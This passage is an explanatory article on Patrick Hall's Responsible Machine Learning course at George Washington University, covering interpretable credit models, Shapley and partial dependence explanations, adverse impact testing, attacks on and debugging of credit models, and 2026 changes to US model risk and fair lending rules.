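# Patrick Hall's Responsible Machine Learning course at George Washington University and his list of responsible AI resources

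## Patrick Hall, his course and the basic terms

Patrick Hall is a teaching assistant professor of decision sciences at the George Washington University (GWU) School of Business in Washington, D.C. He teaches a graduate course, Responsible Machine Learning, and publishes its materials for free on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Since 2018 he has also maintained a GitHub page named "awesome-machine-learning-interpretability", a curated list of tools, papers and official guidance on the same subject.

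In machine learning, a computer uses records of past cases to find a rule for making predictions, called a model. A bank, for instance, can use the repayment records of earlier borrowers to predict whether a new one will repay. The model may be accurate on average and still treat some groups unfairly, or give answers that nobody at the bank can explain. Responsible machine learning is Hall's name for building models that are transparent, fair, robust and secure, and for governing their use.

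### Hall's teaching and earlier work

Hall came to GWU in 2015 as an adjunct (part-time) instructor, teaching graduate classes in data mining and machine learning. He became visiting faculty in 2020 and joined the teaching faculty in 2023, according to his *Curriculum vitae*. In November 2025 the GW School of Business (2025) appointed him its first Chief AI Officer, to take stock of the school's AI work and lead discussion of principles for responsible use. His first report in that post, *Chief AI Officer Report Update 1* (2026), named two apparent gaps in the university's existing policies, nondiscrimination and responsible AI, both of which his course covers.

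The syllabus closely follows Hall's work in industry. From 2016 to 2020 he was at H2O.ai, a Californian software company, where he first built prototypes meant to make automatically generated models easier to understand and less discriminatory. He later managed the features for interpretable models, explanation, debugging and discrimination testing in Driverless AI, the company's product for automating much of model building. Four of the seven lectures cover those four subjects.

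In 2019 he co-founded BNH.AI, a small law firm focused on the legal and technical risks of AI. According to TechTarget's profile *Patrick Hall*, the firm now trades as Luminos.Law. His work there included auditing models and "red teaming", or attacking a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses. He also helped with legal guidance on the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants.

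Hall has also contributed to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. He co-wrote its 2022 publication on bias in AI, and his list of publications includes NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and the 2024 supplement on generative AI.

### The course as a published object

Hall created the course's repository, a GitHub folder for its files, on 16 May 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. On the front page, titled *GWU_DNSC 6330*, he describes "a technical, nuts-and-bolts course" in seven lectures. Every lecture has notes, and all but the sixth have software examples. These are mainly notebooks, which are documents that combine explanation with code that students can run and change. The set textbook is *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), by Hall, James Curtis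 and Parul Pandey.

| Lecture | Subject | Set reading | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainable machine learning models | Textbook, chapters 2 and 6 | 1 |
| 2 | Post-hoc explanation | Textbook, chapters 2 and 6 | 2 |
| 3 | Bias testing and remediation | Textbook, chapters 4 and 10 | 3 |
| 4 | Machine learning security | Textbook, chapters 5 and 11 | 4 |
| 5 | Model debugging | Textbook, chapters 3 and 8 | 5 |
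| 6 | Best practices | Textbook, chapters 1 and 12 | 6 (final assessment) |
| 7 | Risk mitigation for language models | NIST's Generative AI Profile, excerpts | None |

Students can run the notebooks in Google Colab, a service that runs code through a web browser, so they need no special computer. Most of the practice data concern lending. The assignments use preprocessed records of US mortgage applications, and the lecture examples come with a file on credit-line increases. Hall also provides optional software and reading for each lecture. The course website, *Introduction to Responsible Machine Learning*, offers tools for Lecture 1 in both Python and R, the two most common programming languages in data analysis.

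The written course materials are openly licensed under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, if they credit the source. The code is under Apache 2.0, which permits much the same for software. Neither licence covers the textbook, which O'Reilly publishes commercially. Hall's students can look for it through the university library, but outsiders who want to follow the whole course have to find a copy elsewhere.

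Much of the reading is also Hall's own work. He is the textbook's lead author, he worked on the NIST profile, and Lecture 6 refers students to his list. This is fairly common in a specialised course, but it means that students learn about the field largely through one practitioner's choices, though the outline *GWU_DNSC 6290* lists a separate group of readings for Lecture 2 on problems with post-hoc explanation.

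*GWU_DNSC 6290* and *GWU_DNSC 6330* are titles for the same course. In George Washington University's catalogue, *Explanation of Course Numbers*, DNSC 6290 is the number for special topics, meaning experimental offerings and new subjects. DNSC 6330 is a regular course called Responsible Machine Learning, worth 1.5 credits, half as many as a standard class. The course probably began as an experiment and the university then made it permanent. This would fit with Hall now teaching a different class, Practical AI, as DNSC 6290. In December 2025, the Responsible Machine Learning website still used the old number.

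Before taking DNSC 6330, students complete either two short machine learning courses, both of which Hall has taught, or one longer course for managers, so they should already know how to train a model. The GW School of Business page *Patrick Hall* lists his other current classes as an undergraduate course on data ethics and two project courses, one for master's students in business analytics and one for undergraduates.

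It is uncertain whether Hall taught or revised the course in 2026. The school listed it among his classes in June 2026 and the university still had it in the catalogue in August, but a catalogue entry doesn't prove that a class met. The last dated change to the repository is from 7 May 2025, but Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository that same day, so there may be later edits. Some of the reading is old. In March 2026, Hall's page still directed Lecture 6 students to banking guidance from 2011, which regulators replaced a month later.

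### One lending decision

Suppose a credit card customer asks her bank to raise her limit. The bank wants to know how likely she is to default (stop paying what she owes). It has records of past customers, each with some inputs (the balance, the credit limit, whether recent payments came on time) and an outcome (default or no default). Training a model means having an algorithm adjust it until its predictions come close to the known outcomes. The bank then tests the model on records it left out of the training, because a model can do well on its training data by picking up coincidences that won't recur.

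Hall's examples repeatedly use the gradient boosting machine (GBM), a model that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A decision tree is a short series of questions that sorts customers into groups and gives each group a number.

For example, a GBM trained on 100 past customers, 20 of whom defaulted, can start by predicting a risk of 0.20 for everybody. Its error is then 0.80 for each customer who defaulted (1 minus 0.20) and −0.20 for each who paid (0 minus 0.20). The first tree splits the customers on a question that separates large errors from small ones, in this case whether the latest payment was at least two months late. Ten customers were that late, and six of them defaulted. The average error for these ten is 0.60 minus 0.20, or 0.40. For the other 90, 14 of whom defaulted, the average error is about −0.04.

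The algorithm corrects its predictions by only a fraction of these amounts, say a tenth. The late payers move up from 0.20 to 0.24 and the others down to just under 0.20. A second tree then works on the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. In symbols, with *x* for a customer's inputs:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

Here F_m is the prediction after *m* trees, h_m is the newest tree and ν is the fraction, known as the learning rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, most software adds the trees' outputs as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and converts the total into a probability, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The small steps make one tree's mistake less likely to dominate, and later trees can pick up combinations, such as a high balance that matters mostly for people who already pay late. But no one can look at several hundred trees and quickly see why the customer's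 risk came out at, say, 0.45.

An interpretable model avoids that difficulty because its structure lets a person see how each input affects the output. The simplest example is a points table. If the bank deducts 40 points for a late payment and 15 for a high balance, and refuses anyone who loses more than 50, the arithmetic shows the reasons for a refusal. A post-hoc explanation summarises a model's behaviour using a separate method after training. The bank might keep its GBM and use such a method to estimate how much the late payment and the balance each contributed to the 0.45. Unlike the points table, the estimate may describe the GBM's behaviour inaccurately.

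A GBM with monotonic constraints is a middle ground between the two. A monotonic constraint is a rule that the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises, which makes the GBM much easier to follow. For example, it can ensure that more months of late payment never lower a customer's predicted risk. Hall uses a GBM with such constraints in the first lecture and explains one in the second.

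### Why the examples come from consumer credit

If the bank turns the customer down, US law entitles her to the reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, also requires a lender who takes "adverse action" to state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Adverse action includes refusing a requested increase in a credit limit. Regulation B contains the rules under the Act, and the PYMNTS article *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* calls it the "operational rulebook" for how lenders handle applications and communicate such decisions. It requires the bank to give the principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

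This is a clerical task for a lender that uses a points table, but a technical problem for one that uses an unconstrained GBM, since someone has to correctly identify which inputs drove the individual prediction. Credit is a natural subject for a business school because the choice of model decides whether the firm can meet a legal duty, and a future manager needs to know this before approving the model. Hall had also spent years advising financial firms on these questions. In many other uses of machine learning, such as picking which advertisement to show, a firm seldom owes anyone a reason, so it would be harder to show in a course built on them why interpretability is worth the effort.

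In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results alone. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and put new conditions on special-purpose credit programmes. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists these three changes, all in force since 21 July, and none to the duty to give reasons. The loss of the effects test matters more for the bias testing in Lecture 3.

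### Model risk management and the AI RMF

Banks also care how their models work because a wrong model costs money and can harm customers. Model risk management is the practice, developed in banking, of validating, documenting and monitoring models to limit the harm their errors do. For the credit limit model, people other than its builders would ask whether the inputs make sense and whether the bank is allowed to use them. They would compare predicted defaults with actual ones before launch and at intervals afterwards, and someone with authority would decide what to do when the two diverge.

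For fifteen years the reference text for model risk management was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011, which Lecture 6 cites. The Federal Reserve, acting jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), now defines a model in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a GBM for credit risk but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

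The regulators kept the familiar elements, including sound development, validation, monitoring and clear governance, but they expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also said that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it applies to the credit models in most of Hall's course but not to the language models in Lecture 7.

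Later in 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The technology this new term describes may not be new. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* (2026).

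Outside banking, the nearest counterpart to this practice is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI (*AI Risk Management Framework*). *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the four functions at the framework's centre: govern, map, measure and manage.

Governing means setting responsibilities and rules for the whole organisation. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, names the people responsible for each, and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Mapping means establishing the context of one system. For the credit limit model, this includes its purpose, whom it affects and how a wrong refusal would harm them. The bank should then be able to make an initial decision on whether to build the model. Measuring means testing the model, before deployment and regularly afterwards. Managing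 means acting on the results, for example by repairing the model, restricting its use or withdrawing it. Governing is part of the other three functions, and NIST warns against treating the actions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

Much of Hall's syllabus falls under "measure", where NIST asks organisations to explain and validate the model and to evaluate its fairness, bias and security. Lectures 1 to 5 cover these subjects. The Core doesn't prescribe methods or set pass marks, so a bank that adopted the whole framework would still have to decide how to explain a GBM or how large a gap between groups is too large. NIST has been revising the framework, but the 2023 version was still current as of June 2026.

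## Lectures 1 to 3: explaining credit models and testing them for bias

Hall's first two lectures deal with explaining a credit model, and the third with gaps in how it treats different groups.

### Lecture 1: models that people can read

One of the Lecture 1 examples on the course website starts with a penalized linear model and works up to a monotonic gradient boosting machine (GBM). Another trains an explainable boosting machine (EBM). A bank could use any of these three models to predict default.

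A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

p is the probability of default, the x's are the customer's inputs and the β's are the weights. "Penalized" means that training minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty for large weights. The penalty makes the model less likely to rely on coincidences in the data, and some versions set the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. The bank gets a short formula that it can check by hand. But every extra month of lateness has to add the same amount to the log-odds, and a late payment counts the same whatever the balance, unless someone adds a term that combines the two.

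In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) trained a monotonic GBM on a public set of credit card records. The predicted risk stayed low for customers up to one month late, jumped at two months and then levelled off. A straight line can't follow that jump, but a tree can split the customers at two months. It can then split the late payers alone on another input, so the GBM also picks up combinations of inputs.

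*A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* (Gill, Hall, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) explains how the constraint works. If risk must not fall as lateness increases, the algorithm discards any split that would give the later payers the lower value. Splits further down the tree could still break this order, so the algorithm also stops either branch from crossing the midpoint between the two values. For example, if a split gives customers under two months late a value of 0.10 and the others 0.50, no split further down that tree can move the first group above 0.30 or the second below it. Because the value from each tree rises or stays level as lateness increases, the sum across all the trees does too.

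The bank has to choose the directions, and a wrong choice builds an error into the model. Constraints can also suppress real interactions between inputs. Gill and colleagues warn that a strong pattern blocked in one input may reappear in an unconstrained one, which makes the model harder to interpret. Even a well-chosen constraint shows only the direction of an effect, and the size still depends on hundreds of trees.

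An EBM makes the sizes visible as well:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

The first sum has one function for each input, and the second has one for each of a few selected pairs. The software builds these functions from small trees, so they can take almost any shape, including a jump at two months. The bank can print each one-input function as a curve and each two-input function as a coloured grid. Suppose the starting value is −2.0 and the only other terms are 1.2 for the late payment, 0.4 for the high balance and 0.3 for the two together. The total is −0.1, which converts to a default risk of about 0.48.

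An EBM leaves out combinations of three or more inputs. Unless the bank adds constraints here too, the model's curves can also have bumps that a lender would find hard to defend. For example, risk can briefly fall as lateness increases, though a reviewer can see this on the chart.

### Lecture 2: four explanations of a finished model

A bank that already has a GBM can explain it after training. The simplest question is how the prediction changes with one input, such as the balance. For partial dependence, the software sets every customer's balance to the same value, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the predictions:

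PD(v) = (1/N) Σ g(v, other inputs of customer i)

Here g is the model, N is the number of customers and v is the chosen balance. Repeating the calculation for a range of balances gives a curve. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) does the same for one customer at a time, without averaging.

The average can hide a great deal. Take a customer who often pays late, for whom a higher balance means more risk, and another who uses the card heavily but always pays it off, for whom it means less:

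| Predicted risk | Low balance | High balance |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who pays late | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Customer who pays in full | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The balance moves both predictions by 0.20, but in opposite directions, so the partial dependence curve is flat. The two ICE curves cross, which reveals the interaction, so Hall recommends plotting partial dependence and ICE together. A monotonic constraint on the balance would prevent this cancellation, because every customer's curve would have to slope in the same direction.

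Partial dependence has another weakness when inputs are correlated. For instance, setting everyone's latest bill to zero creates records of customers with no bill but a large debt from the month before, and the model may have trained on few such records. Hall suggests putting a histogram of the real values beside the curve to show where there is little data.

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree trained to reproduce the model's predictions rather than the real outcomes. In Hall's credit card example, a three-level tree accounted for about 86% of the variation in the GBM's predictions (an R² of 0.86). The lowest-risk group had no recent delay and had made a second most recent payment of at least NT$4,747.5 (New Taiwan dollars). The tree is a helpful summary, but it leaves about 14% of the variation unexplained and can be wrong about the model's prediction for an individual customer.

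Surrogates for single customers can be worse. Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to predictions for artificial cases close to the customer's. Hall tried LIME on simulated data, where he knew the true rule. For the median case, the GBM predicted 0.30 and the LIME model 0.47. For a high-risk case, LIME attributed the largest contribution to an input that was pure noise.

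Shapley values divide a single prediction among its inputs, using a formula from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.10 knowing neither a late payment (A) nor a high balance (B), 0.30 knowing only A, 0.20 knowing only B, and 0.60 knowing both. If A comes first, it adds 0.20 and B then adds 0.30. If B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

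A: (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30

B: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20

With the starting 0.10, these add up to 0.60, the full prediction. For P inputs the general formula is:

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] · [ g(S with j) − g(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The number of sets doubles with each new input, so a direct calculation soon takes too long. Tree SHAP, the version that Hall uses for GBMs, avoids this by using the structure of the trees.

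In the example, A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, so 0.20 of the final risk comes from having both. The Shapley method gives half of that to each, so someone who sees only the resulting values, 0.30 and 0.20, can't tell that there was a combined effect. There is also more than one way to define a prediction "without" an input. Software usually replaces the input with other customers' values, and the choice of those customers can change the result.

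Even so, Shapley values suit the bank's legal task because they rank the inputs behind one decision. For a customer with a higher predicted risk than 90% of the others, Hall used the ranking to identify three likely reasons for refusing more credit: the most recent payment was two months late, the fourth most recent was also two months late, and the third most recent was zero.

### Rudin's objection and Hall's reply

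Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on explanations of this kind. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) is on Hall's reading list for Lecture 1. A black box is a model that people can't understand because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

Rudin argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant who was refused a loan doesn't know whether hers is one of the wrong ones. Rudin also disputes that black boxes are worth this drawback, because she finds that interpretable models are often about as accurate when the data is well organised and the inputs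 are meaningful, as in most lending.

In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), Hall, Gill and Schmidt concede much of this. The first of their four guidelines is to use explanations to understand a model, which they distinguish from trusting it. They use Shapley values to explain an unconstrained GBM for credit card default, and the explanation shows that the model probably doesn't deserve trust. It relies too heavily on the latest repayment status, often missing defaults by customers who have just paid on time and wrongly predicting default for those who have just paid late.

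The second guideline is to learn how people misuse explanations, for instance to make a discriminatory model look fair. The third is to check surrogate models against methods that work directly on the trained model, such as partial dependence and Tree SHAP. The fourth is to use highly interpretable models for life-altering or high-value decisions, which is close to Rudin's conclusion.

The remaining disagreement is about which models count as interpretable. Hall and colleagues see interpretability as a matter of degree and count a monotonic GBM as interpretable. They also recommend using post-hoc explanations with interpretable models, arguing that even a simple decision tree doesn't directly show how much each input contributed to one customer's score. But a bank that uses Shapley values to identify its reasons for refusing credit is still relying on a post-hoc explanation, however the GBM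 is constrained.

Rudin's point about fidelity applies most strongly to surrogates like LIME, whose predictions can differ from the model's. It applies less to Tree SHAP, whose values always add up to the prediction, though other ways of dividing the prediction among the inputs may also be reasonable. An EBM avoids most of the problem because its terms are the model, and the bank only has to decide how to describe the few terms that involve two inputs. Where an EBM predicts about as well as the GBM, a lender seems to have little reason to prefer the GBM for decisions it has to justify.

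### Lecture 3: the adverse impact ratio

An explanation won't reliably show whether a model disadvantages a group. Lenders generally can't use race or sex as an input, so neither appears in the list of contributions, but other inputs may be closely related to them. To check for bias, the bank has to compare the model's results by group.

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the rate of favourable outcomes in a protected group divided by the rate in a reference group. If the bank approves 42% of women and 60% of men who ask for a higher limit, then:

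AIR = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

A common threshold is four-fifths, or 0.80, which the bank would reach by approving 48% of the women. It comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines. According to Gill and colleagues, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law treats a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 as initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer must rebut. The threshold is a rule of thumb even in employment, and lending has no equivalent as clearly written down.

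Statistical significance matters because a few decisions can change the ratio a lot in a small sample. In a very large sample, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the threshold helps separate the gaps worth acting on. The ratio also depends on whether the bank counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 98% of one group and 99% of the other, the AIR is 0.99, but the first group is refused twice as often.

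The AIR also doesn't measure whether the approvals were sound. Hall and colleagues tested a monotonic GBM on the credit card data and got an AIR of 0.887 for women compared with men, which is above the threshold. But among the customers the model classed as safe, women defaulted at only 0.787 times the rate of men. They suggest that men may have been getting credit they couldn't repay, possibly at the expense of women who could.

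A bank can reduce a gap by training many models and choosing among them. Suppose the model with the AIR of 0.70 has an AUC of 0.80. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random customer who paid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The bank trains 200 more versions with different inputs and settings, tests them on records it left out of training, and drops any with an AUC below 0.79. One of the remaining versions approves 50% of women and 59% of men, for an AIR of 0.85. The bank then tests that version on fresh records, because the best result out of 200 may be partly due to chance.

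This can work because a dataset often supports many models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. The bank needs to know the customers' sex for the tests, but the model doesn't use it. The Lecture 3 reading also covers methods that reweight the training data, penalise bias during training or change decisions afterwards. Gill and colleagues caution that some of the newer methods could break US law. Giving women a lower cutoff than men, for example, would mean treating applicants differently because of their sex.

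### The 2020 experiments

Gill and colleagues combined the methods from the first three lectures in one study. They compared a GBM and an ordinary neural network with an interpretable version of each: a monotonic GBM and an explainable neural network (XNN). A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. An XNN feeds each of a few weighted sums into its own small network and adds up the outputs, so a person can plot what each small network does.

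The first dataset was simulated, with 80,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing. The researchers had written the rule that produced the outcomes, so they could check whether the methods recovered it. The second was a sample of US mortgages from 2018, with 160,338 loans for training and 39,662 for testing. The models used ten inputs, such as income and loan size relative to property value, to predict whether a loan was "high-priced", meaning its annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. A prediction of 0.20 or less counted as the favourable outcome.

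| Result | GBM | Monotonic GBM | Neural network | XNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, simulated data | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| AUC, mortgages | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| AIR, Black to white borrowers | – | 0.776 | – | 0.743 |
| AIR, women to men | – | 0.948 | – | 0.955 |
| Wrongly classed as high-priced, Black borrowers | – | 31.5% | – | 29.5% |
| Wrongly classed as high-priced, white borrowers | – | 15.0% | – | 12.0% |

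The interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than their counterparts. On the mortgage data, the monotonic GBM did about 3.5% worse than the plain GBM on average over eight measures, and the XNN about 1% worse than the ordinary neural network. This supports Rudin's view of accuracy, though only on two datasets. The choice between trees and neural networks made a bigger difference, which the authors attribute partly to how they prepared the data.

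Both interpretable models had ratios below four-fifths for Black borrowers. The XNN's ratio was worse, but it wrongly classed fewer Black borrowers as high-priced than the monotonic GBM did. It made fewer such errors for white borrowers too, and the improvement was larger for them. A bank that looked only at ratios would choose the monotonic GBM and wrongly class more Black borrowers as high-priced. The same happened with one of the invented groups in the simulated data. The authors call the choice of the fairer model a policy question.

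The study didn't test the two unconstrained models for bias, so it can't show whether constraints reduce or increase bias. It recommends searching for less discriminatory models but doesn't try this on these data. The sample contains only loans that lenders made, so it has no information about refusals.

Hall's students work with the same kind of data. Their assignment files come from the public database to which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. The database includes borrowers' race, ethnicity, sex and age, so students can calculate an AIR directly.

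### Disparate impact law in 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment in lending remains illegal. The AIR mainly measures disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law against it.

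The change began with an executive order of April 2025, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). That August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, deleted disparate impact from its examination manual (OBA, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual*, 2025). By spring 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission dropped disparate impact claims on 7 August (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, 2026).

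The CFPB's new rule removes the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims at all, which goes further than a change in enforcement. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the Bureau argues that the Act has no wording about effects and that the original regulation relied only on the legislative history. But regulators had followed the opposite reading for nearly fifty years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

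On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in federal court over the rule. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

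Mortgage lenders still have reason to calculate an AIR, because the Fair Housing Act separately allows disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will matter most outside housing, including in credit card lending. Some state laws still cover disparate impact in those areas. The students' mortgage assignments therefore deal with a legal risk that remains under federal law. For the bank deciding on a credit limit, that risk now depends mostly on the state and on how the courts rule.

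Remediation is also in dispute. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association asked a federal court in September to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The FTC likewise objects that disparate impact analysis requires looking at outcomes by race. A bank does this when it picks the best of 200 models by AIR, even though the model it picks doesn't use race and applies the same rule to every applicant.

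## Lectures 4 to 7: security, debugging, governance and language models

A model can pass the tests in the first three lectures and still be open to manipulation or badly wrong about some customers. Lectures 4 and 5 teach ways to find these problems, Lecture 6 covers the rules and routines for governing a model, and Lecture 7 is about language models.

### Lecture 4: attacks on a model

In an essay for O'Reilly, *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, Hall describes how people might attack an ordinary credit model and what its owner can do about it. The attacks mostly have one of four aims:

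| Aim | What it could mean for the bank | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the training data | The model learns to favour certain people or to discriminate against others | Control over who can change the data, bias tests, a check for unusually good predictions for staff |
| Copy the model | An outsider builds an imitation from the model's answers | Login requirements, limits on the number of requests |
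| Reveal private records | An outsider works out whether a particular person was in the training data | The same limits, plus alerts for requests that closely match training records |
| Force a wrong output | An applicant gets an approval with false or specially chosen inputs | Screening for strange or repeated inputs, comparison with a simpler model |

Many of the potential attackers work for the bank. Employees, consultants and contractors often have access to the training data with little oversight, and some can also alter the program that runs the model. Hall recommends keeping the program under version control, which records every change.

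Some of the defences reuse methods from earlier lectures. Attackers can copy a model by training a surrogate on its predictions, as in Lecture 2, so Hall suggests that the bank train its own surrogate first to see how much an attacker could learn. The bias tests from Lecture 3 may also reveal that someone has corrupted the data to make the model discriminate.

Hall sees complexity as a weakness because a patient attacker may come to understand a complicated model better than its owners do. Reviewers can spot a suspicious rule more easily in a short formula than in hundreds of decision trees. But an interpretable model isn't safer against every attack, because a short formula is easier to copy and applicants who know it can tailor what they report.

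Hall writes that he is not a security expert, and the O'Reilly essay proposes defences without testing them. But the types of attack are well established. The taxonomy in NIST (2025) uses similar categories (data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach) and extends them to language models.

### Lecture 5: finding a model's mistakes

An average accuracy figure doesn't tell the bank which customers the model gets wrong. Residual analysis looks at the error for each customer separately. One common measure of that error is the log loss:

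L = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted risk, and y is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 if she paid. A customer with a predicted risk of 5% who then defaults has a log loss of −ln(0.05), or 3.0. If the predicted risk had been 50%, the log loss would be 0.69. The measure penalises confident mistakes much more than uncertain ones.

In a course notebook, Hall (2020) trains an unconstrained GBM on 21,060 Taiwanese credit card customers and checks it on another 8,940. The average log loss is 0.43. One of the worst errors, a log loss of 2.99, is for a man who defaulted despite a predicted risk of 5.02%. A woman who was two months late had a predicted risk of 89% but didn't default, for a log loss of 2.18.

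Hall then plots the errors separately for each value of one input, the latest repayment status. This simplified example shows the pattern to look for:

| Latest payment | Outcome | Predicted risk | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Paid | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| On time | Defaulted | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Two months late | Defaulted | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Two months late | Paid | 0.90 | 2.30 |

The errors are small when the outcome fits the latest payment and large when it doesn't. A model that made good use of the other inputs would have given a higher risk to at least some of the customers who paid on time and then defaulted. The plot alone doesn't prove that the model underuses those inputs, because some people default after losing a job or falling ill, which no input records. But the Shapley values in the notebook also rank the latest repayment status as by far the most important input.

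To reduce this dependence, Hall adds an input that measures how much a customer's bills vary over six months. The AUC rises only from 0.7804 to 0.7825, and even that gain may not come from the new input, because he also allows deeper trees. He concludes that a real improvement would need new information, such as each customer's debt relative to income.

Sensitivity analysis changes an input on purpose and recalculates the prediction. Hall does this for the customers with the lowest and highest predicted risk:

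| Customer | Original risk | After changing sex | After changing latest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.589 (now two months late) |
| Highest risk | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.672 (now on time) |

The notebook's cutoff for predicting default is about 0.23, so one late payment is enough for the model to predict that the safest customer will default. Hall calls such a large change problematic, but later describes the model as apparently stable on these tests. He then adds that four tests are far too few for real use.

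The 0.589 is also hard to interpret because the altered record shows the man two months late in September but still includes the NT$50,012 he paid that month. A more realistic test would change the related inputs together. Changing a customer's sex has a tiny effect, but it is still necessary to calculate the AIR.

The notebook also compares the GBM with a penalized linear model, which is nearly as accurate (an average log loss of 0.440 against 0.432). The linear model is right and the GBM wrong for 387 customers, 360 of whom paid although the GBM classed them as defaulters. Hall suggests blending the two models' predictions where they tend to disagree. But he doesn't count the customers for whom only the GBM is right, and the models use slightly different cutoffs, so the comparison can't show how much a bank would gain from blending.

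A GBM can rely too heavily on one input even with monotonic constraints, as Hall (2019) found in *Residual analysis for model debugging*. His suggested remedies include collecting more data, blanking out some values during training so that the model learns to predict without them, and adding rules that correct known mistakes. O'Reilly's *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* recommends that anyone unsure where to begin debugging feed the model large amounts of random data, which can reveal software and mathematical bugs that ordinary records never trigger.

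### Lecture 6: the workflow and the banking guidance

Lecture 6 brings the methods together in a workflow diagram, which *GWU_DNSC 6290* credits to the 2020 paper by Gill, Hall and colleagues. For the credit limit model, the methods in the course fit together roughly like this:

1. The bank checks its data, sets some aside for testing and trains a simple model as a benchmark.
2. It trains an interpretable model, such as a monotonic GBM or an EBM.
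3. It uses partial dependence, ICE and Shapley values to check that the model behaves sensibly and that the bank can give correct reasons for refusals.
4. It compares results by group and, if there is a large gap, looks for a less discriminatory version.
5. It examines the errors, changes inputs to see how predictions respond, and looks for security weaknesses.
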